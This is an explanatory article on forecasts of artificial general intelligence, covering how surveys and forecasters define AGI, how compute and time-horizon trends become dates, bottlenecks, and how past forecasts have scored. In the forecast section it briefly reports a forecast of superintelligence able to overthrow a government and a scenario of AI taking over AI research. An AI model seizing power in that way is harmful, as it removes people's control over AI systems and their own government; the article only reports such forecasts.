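# Forecasts of AGI as autonomous agents that outperform people at most paid work, and the bottlenecks they depend on

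## What counts as AGI in these forecasts, and what counts as a bottleneck?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the broad range of work people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Many forecasts use an economic one, under which AGI exists once autonomous AI systems outperform people at most paid work. These forecasts give a year, or a probability for each year, based on assumptions about how fast AI systems are improving and how long the improvement can continue.

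People who doubt the early dates often point to a bottleneck, an input or condition whose scarcity limits the rate of progress even when other inputs grow. A bakery whose only oven is always full can't bake more bread by hiring a second baker. In AI, the usual candidates are chips, electricity, money, abilities that current systems lack, and firms' slow adoption of new tools. Whether any of these delays AGI depends in part on what the forecaster means by AGI.

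### The OpenAI Charter's definition

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter did. The Charter's wording remains useful to forecasters because work is easier to observe than intelligence. But each of its main terms can be read strictly or loosely, and the choice can change a forecast by years.

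In the loose sense, an "autonomous" system finishes a task that a person has set up, then hands over the result for checking. In the strict sense, it takes a goal, divides it into steps, notices its own mistakes and keeps working for weeks, as an employee would. Much of the difference is reliability. Suppose a project has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It would be an excellent assistant, because a supervisor would have to correct only about one step per project. But it would complete the whole project without an error only 36% of the time (0.98^50) if nobody corrected it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems but doesn't give a number for how reliable they must be.

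Whether an AI system outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. The average worker is much easier to beat than the best expert in the field, and a worker who uses AI tools gets harder to beat each year, because the tools improve along with the system being tested. Some forecasters avoid this problem by fixing the human standard at the level of a given year. The answer also depends on how performance is measured. If a lawyer charges $1,000 to review a contract and an AI system does a slightly better review for $3,000 worth of computing, the system outperforms the lawyer on quality but not on cost, and few firms would switch.

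Forecasts also depend on whether AGI means ability or actual use. A system may outperform doctors in a trial long before hospitals let it treat anyone. The trial would be enough under a definition based on ability, but a forecast of actual use also has to account for licensing rules, purchasing cycles and habit.

Whether an AI system can do "most" paid work depends on how work is counted. Suppose there are ten jobs, each made up of ten equally valuable tasks, and an AI system can do nine of the ten tasks in every job. It can do 90% of all tasks but no complete job, so it would qualify as AGI if forecasters count tasks and show no progress if they count jobs. Forecasters can also count hours worked or wages paid. Counting wages gives an hour of surgery more weight than an hour of data entry.

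The phrase "economically valuable work", taken literally, includes building houses, nursing, cooking and driving, so AGI in that sense requires capable robots. Many forecasters count only work that a person could do at a computer, which brings the date forward. They must also decide which year's work to count. Two centuries ago most people worked on the land. Machines now outperform people at most of those tasks, but we don't call the machines AGI because people moved on to other work. AI could have a similar effect. As it takes over tasks, their price would fall, and the work that remains valuable would increasingly be work AI cannot yet do. A fixed list of tasks therefore gives an earlier date than a list that changes with the economy.

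### Definitions that forecasters can put to a survey

Averaging survey answers makes little sense if the respondents had different ideas of AGI in mind. Survey organisers therefore define AGI operationally, by conditions that someone could in principle check.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, judged by the standard of 2025, and at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A footnote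 in the same article instead defines AGI as "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which suggests a comparison with the best humans and omits the cost limit. The panelists forecast AGI's arrival indirectly, by predicting the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that it exists.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has two long-running questions, one about "weakly general AI" and the other about the "first general AI system". Each relies on a list of tests that a single system has to pass. The second list is harder and includes a robotics task.

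AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, uses two other terms in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

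The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly updates its forecast dates, defines three milestones on the way to AGI. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that such a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate white-collar work.

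| Milestone | What the AI must do | Standard of comparison | Physical work? | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, 2025 performance | No | At most five times human labour |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a Turing test (a judge tries to tell it from a person), a pronoun-comprehension test and a school mathematics exam; learn an old video game | Fixed scores | No | None |
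| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Pass a longer, adversarial Turing test, an exam in many academic subjects and a programming test; assemble a model car | Fixed scores | Yes, one task | None |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Automated Coder | Coding at a leading AI company | All the company's software engineers | No | No fixed limit |
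| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | A team of the best researchers without AI | No | No fixed limit |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | No | No fixed limit |

None of these definitions is simply a stricter or looser version of another. LEAP's AGI can cost more than the people it outperforms, in which case it would not count as HLMI. Yet it must beat nine in ten professionals in every desk-based occupation, while the Charter requires only "most" work. The Metaculus tests are easy to score but may not measure the abilities that matter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition as both too strict and too loose. Because robotics lags, a system could do remote jobs or help with research and still fail. A system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs, because none of the tests check whether it can work toward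 a distant goal or produce a new scientific insight.

The first two AI Futures milestones are defined by a company's preference instead of a list of tasks. An AI could be worth more to a company than all its engineers while still failing at some things they do well, because the company is comparing total value. These milestones also concern only AI companies, so human accountants, lawyers and teachers might still do most of their present work after an Automated Coder exists. Of the three milestones, only TED-AI resembles AGI in the Charter's sense, though its standard is higher (top experts, virtually all tasks) and its scope is narrower (no physical work).

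### How far wording moves a date

AI Impacts has asked researchers about both HLMI and the automation of all occupations since 2016, so its surveys give a rare measure of how much wording changes a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

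AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098, a gap of 56 years, according to the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication. These are good reasons to be careful with the two dates, but they matter less for the gap between them, because the same kind of researcher answered both questions at the same time.

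Other factors move the date by less than the wording does. The 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, so eight years of AI progress brought it forward by 19 years, about a third of the current wording gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, also found a 44-year difference by region, with Asian respondents expecting HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

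The gap is odd because full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the gap the weirdest part of the exercise. He asks whether the respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, for generations without the remaining jobs becoming automatable.

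No single respondent necessarily holds that view, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains. But the groups would have to differ enormously to account for the gap, and the occupation question has produced the later dates in survey after survey. More plausibly, the two wordings bring different things to mind. "Every task" suggests a list of skills, while "every occupation" may make people think of a surgeon or a priest and everything that could keep a capable machine from taking that person's job. Some respondents may think about adoption despite instructions not to. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio, but suggest that definitions and question framing explain part of it.

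AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the two sets of answers. It rates the effect on how people understand the results as high, but expresses only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement. Pooling stops commentators from quoting whichever date suits them, but the combined year doesn't answer either question, and a reader who sees only that year can't tell that the two groups disagreed by decades. Quoting both dates is clumsier but gives the reader more information.

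Under looser definitions, some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. That definition has no condition about autonomy, cost or paid work, and the sample is small, so the result does not contradict the later dates in other surveys. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* notes that the same person often uses different definitions in different years, so part of an apparent change in someone's forecast may come from a change in definition.

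### The quantities behind the dates

Many forecasts start from a few quantities that grow at fairly regular rates. The most basic is compute, the amount of computation a developer uses to train, test or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts its data well. For the language models behind most current AI, a common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

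Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute. If a new training method needs only a third of the computation its predecessor needed, a developer with the same chips can act as though it had three times as many. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

A developer that uses four times as much compute as before and adopts a method that makes training three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. This formula is a simplification because it applies the same efficiency gain to training runs of every size, while some methods save much more compute on large runs than on small ones.

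A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time, called its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, which takes a little over three years if the doubling time is four months and ten years if it is one year. When two quantities are multiplied, their doubling rates add. Suppose training compute doubles every 6 months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 12. Effective compute, the product of the two, then goes through 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 of a doubling per month, or one doubling every four months. If chip supplies stopped growing and training compute stayed flat, effective compute would still double every 12 months if researchers kept finding improvements at the same pace. They might not, because testing new methods takes compute.

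Whereas compute is an input to an AI system, a time horizon measures what the system can do. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, a figure the Forecasting Research Institute cites. This means the model succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person about that long, however long the model itself takes. The success rate matters because a model that completes long tasks half the time may be dependable only on much shorter ones. A time horizon comes closer than an exam score to measuring what the Charter calls "autonomous", but a measurement on software tasks leaves out most of the economy.

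### Ceilings, drags and delays

Whether a bottleneck delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. A lack of good robots would delay HLMI and Metaculus's general AI system but not LEAP's AGI. If a chip shortage raised the price of running AI, a system with sufficient abilities could still exceed LEAP's cost limit. Slow adoption by firms would delay AGI defined by actual use, but it would not directly affect either of AI Impacts' milestones.

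Shortages also affect a forecast in different ways, which a simple formula can distinguish. If a milestone is N doublings away and each doubling takes time d, the milestone arrives after N × d.

A ceiling stops growth. For example, a data centre whose only power line carries 100 megawatts might draw 12.5 megawatts today and double its demand every year. It would reach the limit after three years, and more money for chips would then make no difference until someone built another line. In the formula, a ceiling limits how large N can be. The ceiling would not affect the date of a milestone that needs 50 megawatts, but a milestone that needs 200 would never be reached on that path.

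A drag lengthens the doubling time, d. Suppose researchers who used to double the efficiency of their methods every 6 months have used up the easy ideas and now need 12. A milestone two doublings away then takes two years instead of one, and a milestone six doublings away takes six years instead of three. The delay grows with the number of doublings left, so the same drag matters much more to someone who believes AGI is far off than to someone who believes it is close.

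A delay shifts the schedule without changing the growth rate. If a transformer for a new data centre arrives 18 months late, and the operator then expands at the planned pace, every later milestone comes 18 months late. The formula becomes N × d + L, where L is the time lost. Companies can often reduce L by planning. If they know the lead time, which is the time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it, they can order the transformer early enough for L to be zero.

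The same shortage can be a delay, a drag or a ceiling, depending on its details. A two-year wait for a grid connection is a delay. If the wait grows with every new application, it is a drag because it slows each round of expansion. If the grid operator refuses all new connections, the refusal is a ceiling for as long as it lasts and the company has no other source of power. A forecaster who knows only that electricity is scarce cannot tell whether to add two years, double the remaining time or remove the date.

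## When do experts and commentators expect it?

As of late 2026, forecasts of AGI or something close to it range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The earliest dates come mostly from a small group of people who follow AI progress closely. Large surveys and expert panels give much later dates.

### The forecasts as they stand

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the LEAP panel in April and May 2026, more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents gave their dates of 2042 and 2098. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the experts' median year assumes AGI by 2100, it implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80%.

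Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

Among people who have run the leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis has given the most recent forecast. He told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive by 2028 or perhaps 2029 (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*, 2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him as head of Google DeepMind in August (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026).

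The best-known statements by the other two heads are older. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, collects them in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). In early 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years, or by early 2028. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but gave no date.

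On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment that AI development at Anthropic was moving at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Several forecasters brought their dates forward within two weeks. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) and gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In the same interview he described AI "much better than humans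 at almost everything", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

Mowshowitz himself is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he says superintelligence is unlikely that soon. His main reason is that faster AI research is weak evidence about whether AI will master other kinds of work.

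Others expect AGI later, or by another route. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that it was about a decade away. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who research AI trends, appeared on the same podcast in an episode called *AGI is still 30 years away*. Toby Ord, a philosopher who analyses what AI progress costs, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that he expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, progress in language models is a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

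| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | Feasibility, not adoption |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Full automation of labor | 2098 | Feasibility, not adoption |
| Dario Amodei | Early 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a data centre" | Quite likely within two to three years | None given |
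| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% chance) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None given |
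| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 | None given |
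| Tadepalli | 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | None given |

Differences in definition explain little of the gap between 2027 and 2050. TED-AI sets a higher human standard than LEAP's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving more than 20 years before the panel's median date. LEAP's cost limit could add some delay, but probably not two decades. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, which may account for some of the gap. Most of it seems to come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

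The AI Futures forecast assumes that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI development. If they do, AGI could arrive in 2032 without proving the forecast wrong. This makes the forecast harder to check and less useful to someone who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive.

### How the dates have moved

Many forecasters brought their dates forward in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in July 2031. *AI 2027*, published that April by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo"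 (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*).

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one the group considered most likely, and their median dates were later, though many readers took 2027 as the date the group expected. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think it more likely than not that AGI will come after 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. The group kept the earlier year partly because it "would be annoying to change".

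In the second half of 2025, expectations shifted back towards a later arrival. Developers had hoped that training on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models good at messier work such as organising an event. Wiblin says it mostly didn't. Analysts also worked out that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, which takes a great deal of computing every time someone asks a question. Increasing a model's thinking time from zero to one minute was manageable, but the world did not have enough chips to increase it from one minute to 100 in ordinary use. Many people therefore expected progress to slow in 2026. By January 2026 the Metaculus date had moved to November 2033, more than two years later than at the start of 2025.

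The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of this delay came from correcting the model. The group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. According to Wiblin, the earlier model had also left out the tendency of improvements to become harder to find, and including it added one to two years. Kokotajlo also said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and he gave his own date as "around 2030". The new model's date for superintelligence was 2034, according to The Independent.

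A few months later the group reversed course and shortened its timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo now estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5 months, down from 5.5 months before.

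Kokotajlo also made a change that relied more on judgement. He reduced the 80% time horizon he assumed an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3). Someone less impressed by the model could accept every measurement in the update and still forecast a later date.

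In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, METR's report prompted the largest revision so far. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. The November dates aren't directly comparable with the April ones, which were for an Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build, so the change since April is larger than the drop from mid-2028 to 2027 suggests.

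Kokotajlo's headline year has gone from 2027 to 2028, then to about 2030, and back to 2027 in a little over two years, though the milestone he was forecasting also changed at times. Metaculus forecasters moved less. In July 2026 their forecast was October 2032, which was 13 months earlier than in January but more than a year later than at the start of 2025.

Hassabis's forecast has barely changed. In early 2025 he said that AGI was probably three to five years away, or roughly 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 he said "two to three years", which means late 2028 to late 2029. The new dates fall inside the old range, though news reports presented the forecast as shorter, which it is when counted from the day he spoke.

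The pessimism of late 2025 now looks premature, at least about 2026. Wiblin had doubts about it even as he explained it in January 2026, pointing out that AI companies have repeatedly exhausted one way of turning computing into better models and then found another. Nobody could know then whether they would do so again, but the 2025 forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

### How forecasts have scored

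Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he later joined the LEAP panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), he compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results. He covered tests, including FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming problems), and measures of how much people use AI, such as revenue.

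| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Below Todd's | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Well below Todd's | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
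| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

AI progress exceeded the typical forecast on every measure. Todd's forecasts were more accurate than most, but the two that were clearly wrong both predicted much slower progress than occurred. He expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI came within three points of that in September 2026. Revenue is the only measure on which he may have been too optimistic.

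Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and on its lower part the score multiplies by a similar factor in each period, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and adds another two for the next period will end up much too low.

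The biggest miss was in mathematics. Respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven questions with a prize of $1 million each, one of which is solved). In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians may take several years to confirm it. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If the proof holds, the survey's median was about 28 years too late, which is a good reason to suspect that the same researchers' later dates, including 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, are too late as well.

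In a 2026 article on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the forecast quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario begins in April 2025 and moves from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 32 to 51 months, falling between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing and research staff to delay these events further.

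The figure depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions into categories before averaging them. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July 2026 more data had raised their preferred estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%. The scenario forecast revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they had published specific numbers in advance, so other people can check them.

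Forecasters were too cautious about how much AI would speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's August models, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large in November 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. These misses are less certain than the ones on test scores, because METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If it were 1.3, Greenblatt would not have been far wrong.

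Ramez Naam judges the fast forecasts less favorably. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. The gap widened between June and October 2026, because the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam and Todd can both be right, because Todd mostly looks at test results and sales, while Naam looks at work inside two companies.

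This limits what we can conclude about AGI from a good record of forecasting benchmarks. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 could have made the same forecast for FrontierMath in 2026. They disagree about whether the trend will continue and whether skill at tests will turn into skill at jobs, and scores from 2026 can't settle either question. The forecast errors are also correlated. If AI in general improves faster than expected, it will beat the forecasts for mathematics, programming and task length together, so the five lines in Todd's table are weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

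Todd reports that AI has had little effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. Sceptics can fairly cite this against anyone who predicted early upheaval. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because many people who expect AGI soon also expected the economy to look normal until shortly before then. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as usual for a while.

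### Who makes the forecasts, and what they stand to gain

A panel's median depends on who joins it. Few of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those with strong views about AGI may have been more willing to answer. LEAP recruits its members, but they have many questions to get through, and Todd describes his own answers as "rushed". Some of the forecasts behind a precise-looking median year of 2050 may have taken only a few minutes.

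Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, which usually resolve within months or a few years and have similar cases in history. AGI has no such precedents, and a superforecaster gets no feedback on a forecast for the 2040s. Superforecasters also lack access to the models that AI companies use internally before release, which are more capable than the public ones. In Todd's comparison, they and the general public underestimated recent progress the most. But they have the advantage that their income and status rarely depend on AGI arriving soon.

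The heads of AI companies see unreleased models, but they also need investors, customers and talented staff, who are easier to attract if AGI seems close. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, according to Mathur. In the same article, Kavukcuoglu describes AI that helps to build better AI and lists Google's advantages in computing and chips. He may well be right on both counts, but someone in his job would have reason to tell investors this even if it were untrue.

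Even so, Todd finds that company heads were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. What they said would happen in six months took between six and 18, or one to three times as long. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's two to three years would give two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. A correction based on short forecasts may not apply to long ones, but it's a better starting point than dismissing the statements altogether.

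Employees' forecasts may be somewhat more informative than those of their chief executives. Some company researchers whom the AI Futures Project respects kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that AI research would soon be automated, and the group counted this as weak evidence that it would be. The group reasons that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect it should count a little in its favour.

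Mother Jones describes the forecasters with the earliest dates as a small world and points out that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Cotra has said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She, Christiano, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures forecasters were all responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied the question separately. Commercial interest doesn't explain their views well. Christiano, for example, sits on OpenAI's board but is asking the laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress.

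METR depends on the companies it assesses. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which decided what they could publish. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. An outside reader can't tell whether the missing data would strengthen or weaken the conclusion. Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

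Tadepalli finds the reaction to the report "suspiciously asymmetric". He points to contrary evidence, such as Google's new Gemini models, which caught up with rivals that supposedly had better AI to help with their research. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the forecasters should have moved months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing a similar acceleration. If he's right, we should expect a large correction in one direction. Todd found that forecasters had been too slow on almost everything measurable, which lends Mowshowitz some support but doesn't show that the November correction was the right size.

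## How do forecasters turn a trend into a date?

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to decide where AI stands today, what level it has to reach, and how fast it is advancing. Forecasters disagree mainly about what to measure. The oldest method counts the computation needed to train an AI system, and a newer one uses the length of the tasks AI can complete. The AI Futures Project combines the two and adds the effect of AI on its own development.

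### Compute anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when someone would be able to afford the computation needed to train it.

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra took reference points from biology, which she called anchors. The human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so growing up and learning a trade takes a brain roughly 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Several estimates for training a brain-sized neural network fall between these two figures. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one probability distribution.

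She then projected how fast developers would approach these totals. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that algorithmic progress would halve the amount required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 2.5 years, effective compute doubles 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 times a year. Each factor of ten in the requirement then adds about two and a half years. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, which corresponds to more than 40 years at this rate.

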